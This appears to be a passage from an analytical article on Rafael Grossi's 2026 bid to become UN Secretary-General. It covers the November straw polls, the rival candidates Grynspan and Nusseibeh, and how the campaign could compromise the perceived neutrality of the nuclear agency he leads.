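The straw polls for UN Secretary-General do not settle whether working with Russia legitimises the occupation. In the ninth, on 20 November, three votes against Grossi apparently came from veto powers (Deccan Chronicle, *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll*, 2026). The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, asked candidates without enough support to "step aside" (Massoud, *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*, 2026).

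Grossi stayed in the race. In the tenth poll, on 30 November, he received seven votes in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). By then Ustinov had announced Ferapontov's appointment, but the number of permanent members opposing Grossi had not fallen. The ballots are secret, so Russia could be one of those three or one of Grossi's supporters. Even proof that Russia backed him would not show that he had given a job in exchange for its vote.

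Grossi's prospects of becoming UN Secretary-General looked poor in early December. A successful candidate needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had 11 votes in the last poll, though two permanent members opposed her. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, said that most diplomats were concentrating on her and on Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, whom only one permanent member opposed. The Council had not agreed on anyone by 4 December, and António Guterres's term ends on 31 December.

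Even without a deal, Grossi's campaign is a problem for the agency because both sides can attribute any decision of his that they dislike to it. If he blamed Ukraine for a drone attack, Kyiv could say he was courting Russia's vote, and Moscow could accuse him of courting the West if he blamed Russia. He could have reduced the suspicion by delaying senior appointments that affect the permanent members until the race was over. If he loses, he can remain Director General until his current term ends in December 2027, with Ferapontov as one of his deputies.
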